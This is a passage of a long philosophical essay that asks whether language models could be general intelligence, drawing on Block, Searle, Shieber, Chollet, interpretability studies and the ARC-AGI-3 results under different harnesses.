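3. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds the recorded strings that begin with it, chooses one at random and types that string's second sentence.
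4. The judge replies. The machine finds the strings that begin with all three sentences so far, types the fourth sentence of one of them, and continues like this until the hour is up.

The machine replies sensibly to anything the judge types, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once, taking black against one and white against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. Jones's moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence that he can play chess.

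The argument shows that sensible output doesn't logically guarantee intelligence, but not that intelligence requires a mind like ours. Block imagines that we trade with Martians, enjoy their films and only later discover that they process information differently from us. He thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. He also accepts that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems could have an intelligence of its own, even though people built it. He admits he can't say much about what the missing "richness" consists of. So he has ruled out one way of producing answers as intelligent, and whether a language model works that way is a separate question.

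In *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014), Drew McDermott disputes Block's conclusion that a lookup table is no more intelligent than a toaster. He rules out tables made by having sentient beings act out the replies, since those beings would be doing the thinking. Instead, he considers software that starts with a computer model of a mind and automatically rewrites it as a table that gives the same replies. He concludes that anyone who would credit the original program with mental states should credit the table too. But rewriting the program this way means working out every answer in advance, so Block could reply that any thinking took place then and that the finished table only stores the results.

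### How big the table would be

Block estimated that an hour's conversation would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. A table that covered every 100-token prompt to a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would also be impossibly large, with 50,000¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10⁴⁷⁰.

Most of those prompts are gibberish, so the figure somewhat overstates how many entries the table would need. Shieber uses an estimate that English carries about five bits of information per word, because much of what people write is predictable. A hundred tokens is about 75 words, or 375 bits, which still leaves around 2³⁷⁵ likely prompts, or about 10¹¹³.

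The same estimate gives the longest conversation that a table of a given size could cover. Each extra bit of conversation doubles the number of entries, so the length grows only with the logarithm of the storage. Even if each entry took up a single bit, the limits would be:

| Storage | Bits | Longest conversation covered |
|---|---|---|
| A model with a trillion 16-bit weights | 1.6 × 10¹³ | about 9 words |
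| A ball one mile in radius, with a terabit in every cubic centimetre | 1.7 × 10²⁸ | about 19 words |
| The observable universe, at Shieber's generous limit | 10²⁰⁰ | about 135 words |
| 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times that limit | 10¹²⁰⁰ | about 800 words |

For a table that fills the universe, Shieber assumes that every region 10⁻³⁵ metres across could store a bit. People speak about 200 words a minute, so even this table would run out in less than a minute of conversation. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he adds that a stored answer can't travel to the judge faster than light, so most of the universe is too far away to use for storage and the limit falls to about 27 seconds.

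One gap remains, because a judge asks only a few questions and a small table could hold the answers to those. Shieber closes it with an argument about sampling. If you throw darts at random at a board and most of them land on red, you can infer that much of the board is red. Similarly, suppose a machine can respond sensibly in at most half of all possible conversations, and a judge picks k conversations at random. The probability that the machine does well in more than three-quarters of them is less than

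e^(−k/16)

which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A machine that keeps passing can therefore almost certainly handle more than half of all conversations, including the ones that nobody tried. No table that fits in the universe could do that once the conversations are more than a minute long. The judge does have to choose the conversations at random, and the machine's makers must not know them beforehand.

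### Whether size answers Block

Block expected the objection that his machine could not be built, and he replied that it only has to be logically possible. Similarly, a definition of water as any clear liquid that is safe to drink would fail if another such liquid were possible, even if no chemist could make it. Block also thought the machine might be physically possible in a part of the universe where matter is infinitely divisible. Shieber answers that physics limits how much information a region can hold according to its surface area, however finely its matter divides.

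Someone could also redefine intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block says that this concedes his main point, because the new condition is about what happens inside the machine. He also suspects that the definition would need further amendments. A computer could produce your replies by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body, without exponential growth in storage, and he doubts that it would be intelligent. This argument is weaker, because many people would say that such a computer contains a working copy of your brain. Shieber reports that Block later thought a similar claim, about simulating a person's psychology, went too far.

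Shieber agrees with Block that passing a test doesn't logically entail intelligence. But he argues that if we assume the machine fits in the universe, its behaviour can be extremely strong evidence that it isn't just looking things up. Both can be right, since Block is discussing what "intelligent" means and Shieber is discussing what a judge could reasonably conclude about an actual machine. Shieber's point matters more for judging an actual language model.

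Tim Maudlin, who made the comparison with imitation fruit, calls the size reply "beside the point" in his comments on Daily Nous. Once we know that an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, he says, it is an open question how large such a system would have to be, and language models show that it can be much smaller than the universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what he needs to show. He is right that ruling out a complete table doesn't rule out other unintelligent methods. Block himself suggested one that combines a fairly small set of recorded conversations with a bag of tricks like ELIZA's.

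It is less clear how much a compact program would need inside it. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports the common answer that we could explain such a program's success only by supposing that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. He finds this very interesting but hesitates to accept that two programs could give identical replies, yet one would have a mind and the other wouldn't because of how their sizes grow with the length of the conversation.

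Aaronson concludes only that anyone who says no computer could ever pass Turing's test has to argue about resources, because a big enough lookup table could hold the replies for any conversation of limited length. They could claim, for example, that no program could pass with far fewer resources than the table. The models that passed in San Diego are good evidence against that claim, at least for conversations of five to fifteen minutes, because a table of their size could cover only the first few words.

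### The Chinese room

Searle's argument is also aimed at compact programs. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines himself alone in a locked room. He knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, which they call a script, a story and questions, along with rules in English for matching the characters by shape and choosing which ones to pass back. They call the rules a program and the characters he returns his answers. With good enough rules and enough practice, he gives answers as good as a native speaker's.

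The man in Searle's Chinese room doesn't understand a word of Chinese, even though he has done everything that a computer does when it runs a program. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding. He thinks that brains produce intentionality through their physical causes and effects, and that an artificial mind would have to duplicate those causal powers. So he doesn't rule out a thinking machine. But according to Aaronson, Searle has made clear that if his best friend turned out to have a microchip for a brain, he would conclude that his friend had never been a person.

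The systems reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* discusses, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head, so that he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply can say, odd as it sounds, that his brain would now be running a second system that understands Chinese, though he can't report its understanding.

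Much of the appeal of Searle's argument comes from how easily we can picture a man with a rulebook. If the rules were a language model with a trillion weights, and the man did one multiplication a second, he would need about 32,000 years to produce a single token. Nobody has reliable intuitions about such a process. Searle could reply that multiplying for longer adds no meaning, and it is unclear what would persuade either side. Shieber declines to argue with the claim that no symbol-manipulating system could be intelligent, calling it an "article of faith".

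The Chinese room argument doesn't limit what a program can do. Searle assumes the room's answers are perfect, and his objection would be the same if the room also proved theorems and ran a company. Someone who uses the definition in OpenAI's charter, under which AGI outperforms people at paid work, can accept the whole argument and still call such a room AGI. The argument matters only to those who think AGI must understand what it says.

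### Knowing how a model was built

Several critics of the *Nature* comment objected that what we know about models changes what their behaviour shows. Maudlin adds to his fruit example that an excellent answer is weaker evidence of intelligence if the person giving it had a phone. His case relies on other people producing their answers much as we do, but he admits that nobody knows how we do it, so it is hard to say how similar to us a model would have to be.

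In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in Nature, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) says that the comment treats both people and language models as black boxes, when only the human mind is one. He argues that engineers know the operating principle of a language model, statistical optimization of token prediction, and that this principle is enough to explain what the model does without appealing to intelligence. He allows that AGI is possible, but says that establishing it would require evidence that a system's behaviour "cannot be fully accounted for" by its known mechanism.

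Engineers know how they trained a model, but that doesn't tell them how the trained network gets its answers. According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), researchers still have no unified account of how language models do arithmetic. Even a full explanation wouldn't count against intelligence. If neuroscientists one day explained everything a person says by the firing of neurons, we wouldn't conclude that the person had never been intelligent. Vannacci could say that people are exempt because our concept of intelligence comes from them. That would explain why people need no test, but not why being explainable should disqualify other systems, since a full explanation of how an aeroplane stays up doesn't show that it isn't flying.

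The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, raises the more basic question of what would make it true that a machine is intelligent, whereas Turing's test is about what would lead us to judge that it is. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to prove that he has found gold, because pyrite would pass too. Feser thinks the *Nature* comment has the same problem, since a good simulation of intelligence would meet its definition.

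He also thinks we know that models only simulate intelligence. However amazing a show by the magicians Penn and Teller is, we know it isn't magic because they use illusions and sleight of hand. Likewise, an algorithm responds to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning. In ordinary writing the form is a good guide to the meaning, so the output can look as if the machine understood the meaning. More data makes the simulation more convincing, just as practice makes a magician's show more convincing.

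Feser is right that a test isn't a definition, and Turing didn't offer a definition. His comparison with magic is less helpful. We can call a card trick a mere simulation because we know what the magician did instead of magic, but nobody can say in the same detail what thinking involves and what a model does instead. For some activities, a perfect simulation is also hard to distinguish from the real thing. If a machine "simulates" addition and gets every sum right, most people would say that it adds. The two sides disagree about whether reasoning is like addition or like magic.

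One reader of Feser's essay asked whether there is anything a computer will never be able to do because it lacks intelligence. If there isn't, Feser's view predicts nothing about what models will do, so no achievement could count against it. Another reader asked how people come to understand meanings, since a child learning to talk also learns only from sounds, sights and other people's behaviour.

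Feser says that intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. Researchers may not be able to detect a grasp of meaning in his sense, but they can look inside a model for structures that perform these functions.

### Looking inside the models

Interpretability researchers try to work out which calculations a trained network performs. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz (2025) use findings from this research to ask whether language models are real-life versions of Block's machine, nicknamed "Blockhead".

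One of these findings is called grokking. Suppose we train a small network to add hours on a clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. There are 144 possible sums, and we train it on 100 of them. At first the network behaves like a table of those 100 sums, getting them right and the other 44 wrong. But in similar experiments, networks that trained for much longer suddenly began to get the unseen cases right. The networks usually became simpler inside at the same time, as if they had replaced a list of memorized cases with a rule. Most of this evidence comes from small networks with narrow tasks, so it shows that training can produce a rule but not how often this happens in a large language model.

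Another experiment used a large model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers at Anthropic searched it for patterns of internal activity that corresponded to particular things, and found one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern became active when the bridge came up in different languages, in roundabout descriptions and in pictures, and its strongest activity occurred only for that bridge. When the researchers raised this activity to ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to bring every conversation round to the bridge. When asked about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

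In Block's machine, changing one entry in the table changes only one reply, because the entries have nothing in common. Changing a single pattern in Claude, by contrast, altered its replies on every topic, which makes sense if the model uses the same internal representation of the bridge wherever the bridge matters. Feser would say that this is still only symbol processing, but Block asked for something richer than looking up replies, and a representation that works across languages and pictures is at least a start.

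Models also memorize text. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports an attempt to remove memorized text from a model without damaging its other abilities. The researchers took passages that Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, could reproduce from a 32-token opening. They estimated which weights contributed most to the memorizing, disabled them, and measured the model's loss on other text as a control. Disabling weights in the input layer, which turns tokens into numbers, made the model worse at the control text as fast as it removed the passages. Elsewhere in the network, disabling as little as 0.002% of the weights, about 20,000, could remove all the passages without changing the loss on the control text. In smaller models, disabling one attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the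 text, was enough.

If Pythia's predictions had come mostly from stored passages, removing those passages should have ruined the predictions. The result suggests that verbatim recall is a small part of what the model does and can be separated from the rest. It doesn't show that the rest is reasoning, since a model can predict ordinary text fairly well from word statistics and rules of thumb.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) describes two other studies that found models relying on patterns where a person would reason. Dziri and colleagues (2023) found that models with high scores on multi-step problems could fail when researchers varied the problems systematically. Berglund and colleagues (2024) found that models that had learned "A is B" often couldn't infer "B is A", much as a phone book lets you look up a number by name but not a name by number. However, Hong and colleagues (2025) reported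 that a single direction in a model's internal activity separates questions that call for reasoning from those that call for recalling a fact. The model apparently handles the two differently, though that doesn't tell us how well it reasons.

Behaviour can sometimes reveal how a model reached its answer without anyone looking inside it. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that models sometimes gave the right answer to a school mathematics problem before writing out any working. They might have worked it out internally or remembered it from training. The paper tests which by making small changes to the problems. If a change alters the meaning, such as a different number of apples, a model that remembers the original will tend to give the old answer, while a model that calculates should give a new one. If the problem is only reworded, a model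 that calculates should still get it right, while one that relies on memory may not.

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a language model contains many mechanisms at once, from memorized fragments to compact rules, and that we should ask which of them handles a particular task. A model might therefore calculate the answer to one question and recall the answer to the next. People also do both. Most adults remember that 7 × 8 is 56 but have to work out 17 × 18, and nobody thinks they are unintelligent for remembering the first. It would count against a model if it depended on recall for problems that it should be able to work out.

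### Intelligence and consciousness

Some people who deny that a language model could be AGI mean that it could never be conscious. In *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, Briggs gives the example of a straight line fitted to data. The line gives predictions for inputs that weren't in the data, yet nobody would call it alive, sentient, conscious or self-aware. He argues that AI is also just a model, with far more parts, so making new predictions is no sign of intelligence.

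The line lacks both intelligence and consciousness, but for different reasons. It isn't generally intelligent because it does only one thing, which anyone can check. A language model does many things, so the comparison fails there. The line has experiences only if it feels like something to be that line, as it feels like something to have a headache. Showing that a model can write contracts and prove theorems doesn't tell us whether the model has experiences. A mouse can probably feel pain, though it can do neither of those things.

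People often confuse the two because words like "understand" and "mind" can refer to both. Searle said that programs lack intentionality, but the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought he really meant consciousness. Aaronson lists consciousness, intentionality and personhood as things we might grant a machine that passed Turing's test, and separates them from the practical question of whether anyone could build one. Most definitions of AGI are on the practical side. Of the five kinds described earlier, only Pennachin and Goertzel's mentions feelings. One person may say that a model isn't AGI because it feels nothing, and another that it is AGI because it can do most people's jobs, without disagreeing about the model.

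Evidence about one is also poor evidence about the other. Human text is full of descriptions of feelings, so a good text predictor will write about feelings whether or not it has any. Claude normally said that it was an AI with no physical form, but in the bridge experiment researchers got it to say it was a bridge by turning up one internal pattern. What a model says about its own experiences may be just as easy to change.

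The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, suggests that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take a model to be intelligent. That attitude is reasonable for someone deciding whether to let a model draft a contract, though the quality of the contract matters more than either question. It wouldn't be reasonable for consciousness, because if a model can suffer, mistreating it does harm even if everyone is sure that it can't.

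## Does general intelligence require learning on one's own?

Block and Searle objected to the way a machine might produce its answers. Other critics care more about how it acquired its abilities and whether it can gain new ones. Someone who starts a new job is slow in the first week and usually much better after six months. A language model's weights are normally frozen, so a copy that has answered a million questions has the same weights as one that has answered none. Critics who think general intelligence is mainly the ability to learn conclude that such a model lacks it, however many things it can do.

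This objection is easier to test than a claim about understanding, because learning can be observed in a system's behavior. People still have to agree on what counts as learning and whether the software around a model may do some of it.

### Skill and the capacity to acquire it

François Chollet develops the objection in detail in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He separates intelligence from skill, which he regards as only a product of intelligence. Engineers can get a machine to do well at almost any task they know in advance by building in the solution or training it on unlimited data, but neither method shows that the machine could learn to do a different task.

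Chollet compares general intelligence to physical fitness. It makes sense to call someone fit in general, because people who run well tend to swim well and do plenty of sit-ups, but nobody is fit for the surface of Venus. Human minds have similar limits. People quickly find something close to the shortest route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest. Chollet therefore thinks that generality comes in degrees, and that AGI can only sensibly mean a machine that learns about as efficiently as people do, over roughly the same range of tasks.

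If "sufficiently capable" refers only to skills, a sufficiently capable language model might not be AGI under Chollet's definition. If it includes learning as widely and efficiently as people do, then it is close to true by definition that such a model would be AGI, and the interesting question is whether any language model can learn that way.

### Chollet's formula

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) puts the definition into words: the speed at which a system acquires new skills, divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that it needs to acquire them. Chollet's own formula, in slightly simplified notation, is

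I = Avg over T of [ ω(T) · θ(T) · Σ p(C) · GD(T,C) / (K(T) + E(T,C)) ]

T is a task, and the average runs over all the tasks in the chosen range. θ(T) is the level of skill that counts as good enough, and ω(T) is the importance the evaluator gives the task. C is a curriculum, meaning a particular course of experience that gets the system to that level. The sum runs over all such curricula, each weighted by its probability p(C).

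Generalization difficulty (GD) is the share of the solution that the best possible answer to the practice problems would leave out. A player who has practised every possible deal of a card game has nothing left to generalize, so GD is zero and the player gets no credit for that task, however well they play. K is the share of the solution that the system had at the start, and E is the relevant information it received while learning, measured on the same scale.

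Suppose two systems reach the same standard at the same card game, with GD at 0.5 for both. One has K + E = 1. The other takes in far more information before reaching that standard, and has K + E = 4. The fraction is 0.5 for the first and 0.125 for the second, so the quicker learner scores four times as high even though the two now play equally well.

Nobody can calculate I exactly, because Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce something, and mathematicians have proved that no general method can find that length. In practice, he designs his tests to control K and E. They rely only on what developmental psychologists think people know from birth or soon after: that objects hold together and persist, that some things act on goals, and the basics of small numbers and geometry. He leaves out language and even learned symbols such as arrows.

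In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that everything people mean by "intelligence" reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a manifestation of it. The doubt is reasonable, since an experienced judge who has stopped picking up new skills still seems intelligent in court.

### Learning from the world

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objected in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a language model learns what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what will happen. A squirrel that misjudges a branch finds out at once, but a model that gives a user bad advice usually receives no information about the result. Even if it did, a model with frozen weights could not learn from that information after the conversation ended.

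Sutton's complaint applies more to pre-training than to the models of 2026. When engineers reward a model for writing programs that pass tests, the model does learn what happens when those programs run. But this learning stops when training ends, and covers only outcomes that software can check.

LeCun argues that text is too limited a source to learn from. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in some 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much as all the text that a large model trains on. He concludes that machines should learn mainly from video and from acting in the world. The comparison also weakens the claim that children learn from far less data than models do, since the two amounts are about equal in bytes. But visual input is very repetitive, so a child probably learns less from it than the number of bytes suggests.

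Others object to how much data and computing power language models use. Joscha Bach, another researcher who promoted the term AGI early on, told Musser in September 2026 that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet or use vast computing power for a simple query. He expects such a system to be more compact than a person, to have read far less, and to learn and reason much better. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. His complaint is partly about learning too, since inventing a method means going beyond what one was taught.

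### What can change in a released model

A model with frozen weights can still use new information. Suppose a user writes that a florp is a stool with three legs, then asks whether a florp would rock on an uneven floor. A good model can work out that it wouldn't, because three feet can all touch the ground at once, although its training text never mentioned florps. Researchers call this in-context learning. The definition can affect every later prediction until the harness removes it from the model's input. After that, the model can't use it, because its weights never changed.

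There are more lasting ways to change what a model or its successor can do:

| What changes | How it happens | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The text in front of the model | The user or the harness adds something new | Until the harness drops that text |
| Notes | The model writes to a file, and the harness shows it the file later | As long as the file exists and the model consults it |
| The weights of one copy | Engineers train that copy further, for example on a company's documents | Until someone trains it again |
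| The version on offer | The developer trains a successor with newer data | Until the next version |

Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience after release. Many systems already have some of it if the improvement can be stored in notes, but a frozen model has none if it must be stored in the weights. Brockman, as we saw, considers this difference a detail.

Developers have reasons to freeze the weights. A network uses the same weights for many tasks, so training it on a new one can damage its performance on the old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Users could also teach a model bad behavior. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from its conversations on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day because users had got it to post racist remarks. A model that millions of people share would be an attractive target for similar manipulation. Freezing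 the weights is therefore partly a choice, and it doesn't show that a neural network could never keep learning.

### ARC-AGI-3

The best-known test of learning in an unfamiliar setting is ARC-AGI-3, where Astra's score depended so heavily on the harness. It is the third test in the series Chollet began, and it consists of turn-based 2D games without instructions. Models receive each screen as text and are told which level they are on, but not their score.

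Players score higher by using fewer actions, because each action counts as experience with the game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation that runs the test first had about 500 members of the public play, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Excluding those who gave up makes the baseline stricter. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

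ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. Its standard harness gives every company's models the same plain interface and, between requests, keeps only the notes the model writes down. The other, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories into summaries. "Reasoning effort" in the table is the setting for how much a model thinks before it answers.

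| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best under each harness, but they come from runs with different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 to 81 points. Extra effort made almost no difference with the adapter but generally helped without it, although the "low" setting did worse than none.

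With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize found that once a leading model had worked out how a game operated, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to still distinguish people from machines even after machines began to finish the games. Astra took notes on the games in its own shorthand, recording where things were, what each control did, and the order of its next moves.

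Astra's efficiency in actions is strong evidence against the idea that a language model can only repeat what it has read, but it doesn't measure cost. The adapter runs cost between about $17,000 and $23,000 each, while the human testers received roughly $13 per attempted game. Chollet's formula has no term for computing power, so Astra's score doesn't refute Bach's complaint about waste.

Prior knowledge also complicates the result. Chollet wrote in 2019 that nobody should use a test like this on a system with more built-in knowledge than people have, and a model trained on much of the internet clearly has more. But K counts only knowledge that helps with the task at hand, so Astra's knowledge of French, for example, doesn't count against it. The testers were also ordinary members of the public, many of whom had presumably played video games before.

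Training on other games is a harder case. If OpenAI engineers built thousands of similar puzzles and rewarded models for solving them, the training would raise K when the puzzles shared rules with the test games. But it could also have taught Astra how to explore an unfamiliar game. Chollet puts habits of learning in a separate class and says that in people they are intelligence, so an evaluator shouldn't subtract them.

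ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI, and repeated this when Astra came close. Since it gave the warning in advance, it was not changing its standard in September. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize points out that the real world is messier and more open-ended. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that its next test, ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will contain tasks that require new ideas, which is roughly what Goertzel found missing.

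### The model or the software around it

Some reporters concluded from the gap that the software deserved the credit, as in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI had drawn a different conclusion from an earlier gap. It was puzzled that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, since the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished *Pokémon FireRed*.

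In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders attribute much of the model's trouble with the benchmark to the standard harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older history instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

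If a chess player forgot every plan as soon as a piece moved and had only the score sheet to go on, few people would take the results as a measure of chess ability. But a clever enough player would learn to write better notes, and this second point is close to ARC Prize's position. It told The Decoder that standard settings keep comparisons between companies fair, and it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

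By that standard, models are improving but still fall short. In the spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores below 0.5% for both models. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter in November and 70.3% without it, and that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for Fable 5.2, presumably with an adapter.

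Neither harness measures the model alone, and no test could, because a network can't press a button in a game until some software shows it the screen and carries out its choice. Anyone who judges a language model's behaviour is judging the network together with some software, so the useful question is how much of the work the software did.

Changing one part while keeping the other shows how the network and the software around it each affect the score. With reasoning preserved, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the unpublished ones. The sets of games differ, but a gap that large suggests that the network accounts for most of the difference. With Astra's network unchanged, preserving its reasoning added dozens of points. Both parts matter, but the 99.9% can't be divided into 62.7 points from the network and the rest from the software, because each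 part's contribution depends on the other.

OpenAI uses the same two settings in its ordinary products, and they hold no information about any game. The adapter preserved only text that Astra had produced itself, or summaries of it. If engineers had instead studied the games and added a program for solving mazes, they would have done the learning.

In another experiment, ARC Prize used a harness called PRO-LONG, in which Astra could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then added rules for combat, then a model of how the patrols moved, and finally a script that checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no tools, not even a scratch pad. That is right for a comparison with people, but Astra made its tools after it encountered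 the games, and that is well described as learning.

A robotics experiment shows how ordinary software can limit a model's performance. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a Robocurve test in which Astra directed robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. After Robocurve added tools that let it set movement speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10, with a median time of 4 minutes. OpenAI's coding software had helped develop those tools, so some of the improvement still came from AI.

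Philosophers have debated whether a person's notes can be part of their mind. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined a man called Otto who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while a woman called Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because he always carries it, consults it readily and trusts what is written in it. On that view, notes that a model always has available and relies on could be part of the model's mind, if it has one. Critics reply that Otto's notebook only stores sentences and that he has to do the thinking each time he reads one.

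Deciding whether a system with memory and tools is still "a language model" doesn't require accepting Clark and Chalmers's view. Fixing what the term covers before the test matters more than the name itself. If "a language model" means a network trained first on text, plus a general-purpose harness that its engineers wrote without the test's tasks in mind, the claim that one could be AGI remains a prediction that might fail.

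Achievements also have to be credited to the model that produced them. The AGI Society points out that OpenAI's proof of the Navier–Stokes result came from an internal model more capable than Astra, and that Astra formalized and verified it. A list that combines the proof with Astra's achievements may describe abilities that no single system has.

### Slow learners

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks considered the objection that children learn concepts from a few examples while language models need enormous amounts of data, a difference in what researchers call sample efficiency. They replied, as quoted in a comment on Daily Nous, that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery is just as good as one who took a year.

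Suppose two chess masters play equally well, though one needed only a year to reach that level and the other needed much longer. If both had to take up a new game, most people would bet on the one who learned chess in a year. Their equal skill at chess shows that how well someone does something doesn't depend on how long it took to learn, which Chollet already accepts. But it doesn't show that learning speed is irrelevant to *general* intelligence, because dealing with new situations is much of what "general" is supposed to mean.

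Elisa Freschi, who quoted the reply, makes a different objection on Daily Nous. She thinks the disparity in data is too large to be just a difference between slow and fast learners. A five-year-old has heard perhaps 50 million words, and a large model may train on more than ten trillion tokens, about 200,000 times as many. She thinks the easiest explanation is that a baby can recognise a pattern, while a language model learns through the sheer amount of data. David Duffy accepted that children learn from much sparser data but asked whether this makes the two processes incommensurable. Joshua Harris answered that it is at least strong evidence that they are.

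If Freschi's explanation is right, a system that can learn only from huge amounts of data should be lost in an unfamiliar game with no instructions. The early scores on ARC-AGI-3 fitted that prediction well, but Astra's results do not. Pre-training was still hugely wasteful, but it seems to have contributed, with post-training, to a network that can pick up some new patterns after a handful of tries. A network can therefore be very slow to train but quick to learn once it is trained.

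People who accept this can still disagree about which speed counts. Bach cares about both. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* cites Simon Frieder, whose research group took part in the 2026 ARC competition, as saying that the decisive question is how efficiently an AI acquires the skills for novel tasks, not how many tasks it can do after training. This criterion applies to the finished system. Parents would probably agree with it, since they judge whether a child is a quick learner by how the child learns now, without counting the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced the brain. Chollet answers that evolution could put very little specific knowledge into human genes, whereas training on the internet puts a great deal into a model.

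### Lasting improvement

An ARC game lasts at most a few hours, so a high score is weak evidence of improvement over months. The ARC competition results announced on 4 December 2026 add some evidence, mostly about improvement over shorter periods. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. The best entry scored 91.25%, against 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The previous year's leading entries had needed hundreds of thousands of computer-generated practice puzzles, and Chollet warned about skill gained through this sort of heavy practice.

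Faisal attributes the progress partly to test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts itself to each new task while working on it. In some versions, software updates the network's weights using the examples in a single puzzle. Critics of frozen models have been asking for weights that change during use, but an update made for one puzzle usually doesn't help with the next.

Alexis Fox and co-authors won the first prize for a paper with a method that gives a model a complete record of everything it saw and did, and lets it search that record with code. This bears directly on Brockman's view that memory can be stored in a file. Unlike a summary, a complete record can't leave out an observation that later turns out to matter. But the model still has to know what to look for.

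Another entry is more encouraging for Bach. A network with only 76 million weights, about a thirteenth the size of Pythia-1B, learned from scratch and scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. A system evidently doesn't need to read the internet to solve a fair share of these puzzles. But the score is no evidence that the network could hold a conversation or draft a contract, so it doesn't show that a compact system can be general.

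In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong writes that each model had five practice runs at a task, during which it could save instructions for itself, and was then tested with altered rooms and lighting. All nine models got full marks for steering the robot around packages in a warehouse. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and grasping was a persistent problem.

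Those results fit a common suspicion that notes record facts and strategies more easily than physical skills. It is hard to describe a grip in words, or to teach someone to tie a bow over the telephone. People store such skills by changing their brains. The laundry result doesn't prove the suspicion right, because better controls might solve the problem, as they did with the bottles.

People don't usually treat the ability to form new memories as a condition of intelligence. On Daily Nous, Duffy compares language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, who may forget a conversation they have just had, and denies that such deficits rule out general intelligence. Henry Molaison could hardly form any new memories of facts or events after a surgeon removed parts of his brain in 1953 to treat epilepsy, but his IQ score was slightly higher than before.

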